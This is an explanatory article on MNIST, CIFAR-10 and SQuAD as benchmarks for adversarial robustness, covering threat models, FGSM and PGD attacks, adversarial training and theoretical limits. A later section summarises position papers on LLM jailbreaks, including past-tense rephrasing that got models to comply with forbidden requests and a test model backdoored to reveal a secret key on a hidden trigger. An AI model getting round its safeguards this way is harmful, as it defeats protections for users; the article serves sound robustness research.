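# MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SQuAD as test datasets for robustness research

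## The three datasets and how robustness is measured

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SQuAD are public datasets of examples with known answers, which researchers use to train and test machine-learning models. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains very small colour photographs, and SQuAD contains questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their creators wanted to measure ordinary accuracy, but other researchers later made all three standard datasets for testing robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer after someone has altered the input. An alteration, such as a shift in pixel values or an extra sentence, is called a perturbation if it should not change the right answer.

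### Digits and small photographs

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled MNIST in the 1990s from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had collected from census employees and high-school students. It has 70,000 images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. Each image is a square of 28 × 28 grey pixels, which a model receives as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 255. A handwritten seven, for example, has zeros for the black background, values near 255 along the two strokes, few values in between, and the label "7". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the images as essentially binary, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", and this matters a good deal for robustness.

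Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto created CIFAR-10 in 2009 from a much larger collection of tiny web images and named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It has 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten equally large classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. A typical item is a photograph labelled "frog" in which the whole animal is a blur about twenty pixels across.

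The usual score on both datasets is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. It has long been close to its maximum. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports 99.2% on MNIST for a small network with two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), and 95.2% on CIFAR-10 for a much larger one. Around 2020, models first trained on far bigger photo collections passed 99% on CIFAR-10.

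### Questions about Wikipedia paragraphs

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, from 536 articles chosen at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia. They split the articles into 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. The dataset has 107,785 questions, and every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Version 1.1, which most experiments use, is nearly the same size.

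Two scores are customary. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the reference answers, once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are out of the way. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced):

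$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues describe two people who disagreed only about how much to highlight. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model answers "monsoon trough". Leaving out "the", the reference has four words, and the answer has two, both of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions.

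Because every question in version 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, a model can do well by picking whichever span looks most related to the question. To counter this, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0, which has about 151,000 questions in all. Crowdworkers wrote them so that the paragraph would contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed whaling treaty of 1937 and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. A program that always abstains therefore gets 48.9 F1 on the test set, which is the baseline for judging other scores.

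According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed the human F1 score of 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 after 25 months and the human score of 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0 after ten months. By 2020, the best models had reached 95.4 and 93.0, according to the same report. In May 2024, the top entry on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard was still one from June 2021, with a score of 93.2. A score of 100 would not be meaningful on either version. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the "unanswerable" questions by hand in 2018, they found that 7 had an answer.

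### What an attacker may change

Researchers used MNIST in the earliest work on the robustness of neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. They used MNIST, ImageNet (a set of over a million larger photographs) and images from YouTube. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a spread of 1, more than fifteen times as strong, left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size, and tests with random noise would have missed this weakness.

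To turn this finding into a measurement, researchers must define which changes are permitted. In security research, such a definition is called a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. They recommend assuming full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

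Capability is nearly always a limit on the size of the perturbation. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, two measures of its size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. Turning one black MNIST pixel white has size 1 in both, but shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 and an ℓ2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 may therefore shift every pixel by 0.3 but may not turn one black pixel white, and a model that withstands one sort of change need not withstand the other. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that an existing defence overfits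 the ℓ∞ measure and remains highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes.

The limit itself is the perturbation budget, ε. Custom has settled on a different ℓ∞ budget for each image dataset.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Customary ℓ∞ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | In steps of the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | about 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 |
| ImageNet | varies with image size | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4 |

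Mądry and colleagues used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values in 2017, and Robey (2024) used the same two in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania. The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one. It is defensible because MNIST images are almost entirely black and white. A black pixel raised by 0.3 is still darker than a white pixel lowered by 0.3, so a person can read the digit. A change of that size would destroy much of the content of a photograph, which depends on intermediate shades. Each budget reflects a separate judgement about what people can still recognise, so robustness scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not on the same scale.

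These limits became standard partly because an attack paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defined them carefully. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that many earlier papers never properly defined what "close" meant. He also concedes that real attackers often have no need to stay close to an existing input and may make very large changes or invent a new input. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits by arguing that a model which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, but they accept that a model which withstands small changes may still fail against realistic attacks.

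### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Given a budget, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model f gets right under every permitted perturbation. For n test images x with labels y:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if any permitted δ causes an error. An image counts as correctly classified only if no such δ exists.

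Researchers cannot measure robust accuracy by trying every permitted δ, because on MNIST at ε = 0.3 every pixel can take at least 77 grey levels, which gives more than 10^1,400 permitted versions of one digit. They therefore compute upper and lower bounds. An attack is a search for a harmful δ. If it finds one, the image does not count as robust, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The lower bound comes from mathematical proofs that no permitted δ changes an image's correct label. Images without such a proof may also be robust, so the share with one, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound.

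The upper bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence whose developers reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing it with a single weak attack. An attacker with any budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which makes the images impossible for any classifier to tell apart, so the reported accuracy was high only because the attack was weak.

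### From one gradient step to many

That weak attack was the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It relies on the loss L, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the model's output moves away from the right label y. Training computes how the loss changes with the model's parameters θ. FGSM computes instead how it changes with each pixel (the gradient with respect to x), keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

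$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

A last operation, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, clips any value that has left the valid pixel range.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear model to argue why one small step can have such a large effect. The model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign pushes the sum the same way each time, so the total change is ε × n × the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, that is 196 times the average size of a weight, although no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of the scale. They proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and the results fit. At ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered MNIST digits wrong and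 a deeper network 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a network's error was 87% at ε = 0.1, but this ε is not directly comparable with today's 8/255 because they had rescaled the images.

The loss of a deep network is not a straight slope, though, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
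3. Project back: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget, and clip to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2, on the 0–255 scale, during training and 20 in their hardest test. To support using PGD as a general test of robustness, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be rare perturbations with much higher loss that such attacks don't find. Carlini gives a more practical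 reason for PGD's success. Plain gradient descent was easier to understand than his own earlier attack, which ran 10,000 iterations with several refinements worth about 5% each, and it did nearly as well.

In their MNIST results, the upper bound falls as the search improves. A single network that they had trained to resist attack scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the name and settings of the attack, and researchers now commonly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

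### Adversarial training

The same machinery serves as a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made afresh as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and on their FGSM versions, and a network's error on FGSM examples from MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way merely learn the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD. They put the stronger attack inside the training loop, and stated the aim as a problem with two layers:

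$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer minimization finds parameters that keep the average loss low under those perturbations. In practice, the program takes a small batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current parameters, replaces the images with the results, and makes one ordinary training update on them. It has to run the attack again for the next batch because the model has changed. With 7 PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates lower the worst-case loss if the inner problem is solved exactly and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence that the method works is that the loss fell in the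 paper's experiments.

Results differed greatly between the two datasets. On MNIST, the trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network trained normally. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, even though perturbations were limited to about a tenth of the size allowed on MNIST. Attacks did less damage when the attacker had no access to the model. The strongest attacks built on a separately trained copy left accuracy at 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. After 2017, these two datasets and perturbation limits became the standard tests for defences.

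### Why text needs a different test

None of this carries over directly to SQuAD. A pixel can become slightly brighter and the picture still shows a frog, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "Prague" to "Chicago", and swapping a single word often changes what a sentence means. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which brought SQuAD into robustness research, gives the example of two sentences that look alike but state different facts, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The counterpart of an invisible pixel change would be a paraphrase, but programs of the time could not produce paraphrases reliably, since most edits to a sentence alter its meaning.

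"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tests SQuAD models by leaving the original paragraph intact and adding a sentence at the end that resembles the question but does not answer it. Unlike image models, which fail these kinds of tests by reacting to differences that don't matter, reading models fail by missing the difference between the question and the added sentence and taking their answer from that sentence. The average F1 score across sixteen published models fell from 75 to 36.

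Jia and Liang define adversarial accuracy as the average F1 after the adversary has altered each example. They require that a human still judge the original answer correct and that the new example be close to the old one. Image researchers measure closeness with a norm and mostly assume that the correct answer hasn't changed, but text has no agreed norm, and someone has to read the altered examples to check their answers. A text attack therefore has no ε to bound the size of the change. Its threat model is the procedure that generates the sentences, so two SQuAD robustness scores are comparable only if they come from the same procedure applied to the same questions.

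## Why researchers keep using small datasets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are still the usual tests of image robustness, although the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes them as easy to attack and easy to defend, and recommends ImageNet instead. It names these three datasets as the ones researchers used most to evaluate attacks on image classifiers. A different survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), includes a table of defences, at least twelve of which were tested on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

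### What the counts show

More recent figures come mostly from neighbouring fields. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts the datasets used in papers on model stealing, where an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. The papers use more than 20 datasets in all. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 papers, MNIST in 21 and Fashion-MNIST in 18. MNIST is therefore still more common in these papers than Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. Fashion-MNIST's creators introduced it because researchers had come to see MNIST as overused and too easy, according to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021).

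Robustness researchers seem to have more published models to work with for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) attacks defended models from RobustBench, a public collection, and uses 71 for CIFAR-10 but only 21 for ImageNet. New attack papers also still use small datasets. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025), for example, evaluates its attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

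Small datasets seem to matter less in research on natural damage to images. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 53 studies of how models cope with changes such as noise, blur and rain. Many used ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, and many others made their own test images. But the range of tasks was narrow, as 38 of the 53 studies dealt with classifying whole images and only 4 with detecting objects in them.

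Robustness researchers are not unusual in crowding onto a few datasets. Koch and colleagues measured the same tendency across machine learning with records of 26,691 papers in 133 tasks from Papers With Code, a public catalogue. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If x_i is the number of times that papers in a task use dataset i, and there are n datasets, then

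$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2(n-1)\sum_i x_i}$$

A Gini coefficient (G) of 0 means that papers use all of a task's datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. If a task has four datasets with 60, 25, 10 and 5 uses, the differences between the six pairs add up to 180, or 360 when each pair counts in both directions, so G is 360 / (2 × 3 × 100) = 0.60. The median for a task in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

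None of these figures directly counts how often robustness papers use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SQuAD. They are least informative about SQuAD, because a coefficient for a whole task cannot give one dataset's share. The data for a direct count does exist. For *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a database of 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used a language model to extract the datasets from each paper. They also found that safety and robustness were the fastest-growing topics. The impression that small datasets dominate is therefore well supported for images, though not by a measured share, and the evidence for text is thinner.

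### What an experiment costs

The plainest reason for staying small is the price of computing. Each PGD step adds a gradient computation to a training update, so a pass over the data with ten-step adversarial training costs about eleven times as much as an ordinary one. The size of the dataset then multiplies this cost:

| Dataset | Training images | Values per image | Values in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
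| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels | 1,281,167 | 150,528 | 193 billion |

ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image has 49 times as many values, so one pass over the training set processes about 1,250 times as many input values. If computing time grew in proportion, an adversarial training run that takes a day on CIFAR-10 would take nearly three and a half years on ImageNet with the same hardware and number of passes. This estimate is rough, because many ImageNet networks shrink the image in their first layers and developers can make fewer passes over a larger dataset. But even at a tenth of that ratio, the run would take about four months, and few university groups could repeat it for every variant of a method.

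Testing against attacks also takes a lot of computation. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST in 2017 took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points, which is up to 2,000 gradient computations per image and 20 million for the whole test set. The same number would be enough for 333 passes over the MNIST training images in ordinary training. A test with noise or fog needs no such search, because every model gets the same corrupted images and makes one prediction for each. This probably helps explain why ImageNet-C could become a common benchmark for corruptions while attack research stayed with CIFAR-10.

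*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) illustrates how researchers compromise between dataset size and computation. It starts from existing robust classifiers and replaces only the final stage, so that the model chooses the class whose typical features are closest to the image's. For CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has as many images but 100 classes, the paper describes the standard split into training and test images. For ImageNet, Wang cites the heavy computation needed to generate adversarial examples and uses 10,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing, five from each class, although 50,000 validation images are available. At 224 × 224 pixels, even this reduced test set has 24 times as many input values as the full CIFAR-10 test set.

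Testing on fewer images makes the results less precise. With 5,000 images, sampling error alone puts a margin of about 1.4 percentage points on either side of a robust accuracy of 58%. With all 50,000, the margin would be 0.4 points. Wang reports gains of between 1.5 and 2.7 points on ImageNet. These gains are more reliable than the margins suggest because the old and new versions of each model are tested on the same images, but how much more reliable depends on how many images the two versions classify differently.

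With SQuAD, more of the cost is human labour. Rajpurkar and colleagues had already paid for the questions and answers, so later researchers only had to pay for altering the paragraphs and checking the results. Koch and colleagues count this among the advantages of shared benchmarks, since well-resourced institutions pay to collect and label the data and others can take part without that expense.

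### Earlier numbers, ready-made models and reviewers

Cost cannot be the whole explanation, since there are many small datasets and researchers keep choosing the same ones. *DLA* (2019), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, is unusually open about its choice. It gives two reasons for using MNIST and CIFAR-10, that they allow a comparison with the best existing defences and that people can easily look at the altered images. (It also claims that CIFAR-10 permits tests close to a real-world scenario, which is hard to accept of photographs 32 pixels wide.)

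Researchers reasonably want to compare their results with earlier ones. A robust accuracy of 60% means little on its own, but on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, a reader can compare it with results going back to 2017. A developer who chose an unfamiliar dataset would have to retrain every rival defence on it, using eleven times the usual compute for each. Each new paper that reports a CIFAR-10 score also gives later developers another result to compare with, and so more reason to use the dataset.

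Research on tabular data, such as bank records, gives an idea of what happens when a field has no default dataset. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models for such data. The studies use 61 datasets, 32 of which appear in only one study, and twelve of the studies rely on a single dataset. When two studies use different data, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the method or from an easier dataset. The review also finds that researchers keep using old datasets when newer and more representative ones exist, so the field is slow to change datasets even though it lacks a standard that would make results comparable.

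Ready-made models and code are another reason researchers keep using small datasets. Wang took pretrained robust networks from RobustBench, froze them, and trained only the new final stage, which needs far less computing than training from scratch. The RobustBench sample above has more than three times as many defended models for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet, so a researcher who works this way has more to choose from on the smaller dataset.

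Reviewers' influence is harder to document. According to Koch and colleagues, earlier writers had argued that the need for top results on established benchmarks makes it harder to publish new ideas. Koch and colleagues add that researchers have an incentive to reuse recognisable datasets because this makes their work look legitimate, while the field undervalues careful work on new datasets. These claims are plausible, but they are background to the paper's counts rather than findings from them, and they don't show how often reviewers have demanded CIFAR-10 results.

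Researchers may also choose a dataset out of habit. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) questions whether researchers think about standard datasets at all before using them. It assesses whether 15 papers that use MNIST give a traceable reference, name a version, describe the contents, show an example, and analyse whether the data suit their purpose. A paper could do the first four and still use MNIST only because everyone else does.

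### A right answer that nobody disputes

Tests on small image datasets are also easy to score, which has become more important since researchers turned to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. If an attacker changes each pixel value in a picture of a frog by at most 8 steps, everyone agrees that the answer should still be "frog", and a program can score the test by comparing two labels. SQuAD answers are a little less clear-cut, but a program can still score them.

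*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safeguards and make it produce harmful content. There is no formal definition of "harmful". Early studies searched the output for particular phrases, and later ones mostly asked another language model to judge it. But many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence can also look nearly perfect if it filters outputs in much the same way as the judge does, even though it misses everything that the judge misses.

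A clear task also lets researchers check their own tests. On images, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If it fails, either the attack is faulty or the defence is hiding the gradients that the attack needs. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check does not work for chatbots. At the time, unlimited automated attacks often failed against language models without considerable manual effort, so a failed attack was poor evidence that a chatbot was robust.

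### The case for toy problems

These two position papers contain the fullest recent argument for simple test problems. They appeared independently in early 2025, and Rando and colleagues published a revised version of theirs at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Both groups worry that research on language models will repeat a decade in which developers announced defences that others then broke.

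Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to split the question of whether a chatbot stays safe under attack into parts they can measure. They propose a dataset about a single, easily recognised harm, such as instructions to use slurs, because a program can detect a slur much more reliably than it can judge harm in general. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The model's developers know that a successful attack exists, so if an attack algorithm fails to find it, the fault lies with the algorithm. Schwinn and colleagues also ask reviewers to value reproducible comparisons above record results against the newest commercial model. They argue that university groups are unlikely to lead in large-scale work and are most useful when they test basic ideas under controlled conditions.

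These arguments support using any dataset with the properties that made MNIST and CIFAR-10 useful: a narrow task, an answer that a program can check, and experiments that others can afford to run. But these properties are not enough to make robustness claims reliable. Schwinn and colleagues concede that many early claims of image robustness were too optimistic, even though the threat models were well defined and the data simple. They blame faulty testing and a preoccupation with benchmark scores.

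The simplicity of small datasets did make the mistakes easier to find, however. According to Schwinn and colleagues, researchers used adaptive attacks to get past more than 50 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. They doubt that the same correction will happen with language models, where even the smallest models in robustness benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters and re-testing a defence takes a lot of time and money. This may be the strongest argument for small datasets, because researchers can re-test a claim about CIFAR-10 with little time or money and so have a fair chance of refuting it if it is false.

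Rando and colleagues add that even the toy problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved. Wang's results support this. The strongest CIFAR-10 model that Wang started from classified 93.7% of images correctly when they were clean and 74.1% under attack. The second figure is much higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 under a simpler attack, but the model still gets about one image in four wrong. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too easy as tests of clean accuracy, but that doesn't show they are too easy as tests of robustness. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) makes the same distinction for MNIST, noting that a method that just looks up the most similar training images reaches 95% on clean digits, while resisting attacks was still an open problem.

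Rando and colleagues conclude from this that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope of doing so on broader, vaguer ones. They also accept work on other problems. In their view, a paper may either demonstrate a real security weakness or advance scientific understanding, and it should state which it aims to do. Formal problems serve the second purpose.

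### Where the argument is weak

The conclusion holds only if the toy problem is part of the real one. This is plausible for an image classifier under attack, since resisting tiny pixel changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for resisting all changes. The connection is looser for chatbots. Rando and colleagues discuss an opposing view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, but a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, whatever the input. Schwinn and colleagues mention good results from separate programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. An image classifier outputs only a label, which contains nothing to screen, so experiments on CIFAR-10 could not have led to this defence.

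Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and that image researchers also once trusted detectors that later attacks defeated. This is a good reason to be cautious about chatbot filters, but it does not show that progress on pixel changes must come first.

Researchers also risk improving on the simplified task without fixing the real weakness. Schwinn and colleagues note that image defences that do well against norm-limited changes may fail against a simple shift in colour, a change in the weather or a printed patch. They also note that most leading language models of 2024 complied with forbidden requests when these were rephrased in the past tense. People discovered this weakness, which automated attacks had missed. Because AI is progressing rapidly, a solution to a small, isolated task may also be obsolete by the time it is ready.

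Most researchers stopped at toy problems, though defenders of these problems can answer that nobody has to. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, the 2025 workshop version of their paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe that some researchers studied attacks without a norm limit, but the vast majority stayed with the narrower problem of attacks with one. They also report a view they do not share, that the move to language models is a correction. Some people now argue that the new problems look messier because researchers have finally taken on real security, and that researchers could have invented an artificial limit for text, such as a prefix of fixed length, if they had wanted one.

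Koch and colleagues found that in most tasks, the majority of papers use datasets created for a different task, as robustness research does with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SQuAD. They warn that concentrating on a few datasets can distort the field's view of its progress, partly because a model can get a high score by exploiting accidental regularities in the data. The choice of dataset can also determine whether a method appears to work. When Wang gave one CIFAR-100 model a plain version of the distance-based final stage, its accuracy under one attack rose by 4.6 points. On an ImageNet model, the distance rule without its supporting components lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. The two models differed in more than their data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Wang attributes the failure to ImageNet's much larger number of classes. Adding the components turned the loss on ImageNet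 into a gain of 2.3 points, but a researcher who had tested only on CIFAR-100 would have had no reason to add them.

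## How the data limit achievable robustness in theory

With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues got a far more robust network on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 perturbations were much smaller. Theorists have argued both that something about the CIFAR-10 images rules out a much better result and that better classifiers exist but nobody has managed to train one.

### Robust error depends on distances

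Even the best possible classifier makes some errors on clean images if identical images can have different labels. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, point out that applying an invertible map T to every input doesn't change this lowest possible error. If h is the best classifier for the original images, a classifier that first undoes T and then applies h makes the same errors on the transformed images.

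This argument fails for robust error because the attacker perturbs the image after the transformation, and undoing T may enlarge the perturbation. Suppose T squeezes every pixel value into the range from 0.50 to 0.51. A program can stretch the values back, so the clean error doesn't change. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can turn every image into the same grey image, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

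Ding and colleagues give an example in which the values keep their full range. The inputs are spread uniformly over a cube with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and fall into two classes. In the first version, the class depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. A classifier that checks this coordinate makes no errors on clean points. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε succeeds only if the first coordinate is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε, however large d is.

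In the second version, the class depends on whether the sum S of all coordinates exceeds d/2. The best clean error is still zero, but the attacker can now move every coordinate by ε in the same direction and shift S by dε. The attack fails only if S is at least dε away from d/2. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this happens: the probability that a random quantity is at least t away from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². A coordinate between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the sum of d independent coordinates has a variance of at most d/4. With t = dε,

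$$\Pr\big(|S-d/2|\ge d\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ \frac{d/4}{(d\varepsilon)^2}\ =\ \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

The robust error in the second version is therefore at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With the CIFAR-10 values, d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the robust error is 6% in the first version and at least 92% in the second. The true error in the second version is higher than this bound because a uniform coordinate has a variance of 1/12, which gives S a standard deviation of only 16, while the attacker can move S by 96.

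The comparison assumes that the map from the first version to the second keeps the points uniformly distributed. Most invertible maps would crowd them together in some places, but a volume-preserving map exists because each class fills half the cube in both versions. The 92% applies to the classifier with perfect clean accuracy. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust error of only 50%.

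Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 comes close to meeting the assumption. A point picked uniformly from the cube looks like television static, and Ding and colleagues concede that uniformity is "surely not true for natural images". They also trained a network on MNIST digits with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, and could prove that its robust error was at most 3%. The cube example therefore shows that the arrangement of the data can decide how much robustness is possible, but it sets no limit for either dataset. (Ding and colleagues went on to test the idea on altered versions of both.)

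### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from an assumption that is closer to photographs. They suppose that images come from a generative model, a function that turns a list z of k random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into a picture. They also suppose that the function is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, for some constant L. Then for any classifier that assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, the share of images that a change of size η or less can push into another class is at least

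$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At η = 2L this is 83%. The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that among boundaries cutting off a given share of normally distributed points, a flat one has the fewest points near it. If a flat boundary splits the points into two equal classes, the signed distance of z from the boundary follows a standard normal distribution, so 95% of points are within a distance of 2. A curved or broken boundary between equal classes would have at least as many points nearby. The generator turns a step of 2 in z into an image change of at most 2L.

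Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to a typical length of about √k, so a change of 2L becomes smaller relative to an image as k grows. With k = 100 and L = 1, the change is a fifth of the typical length.

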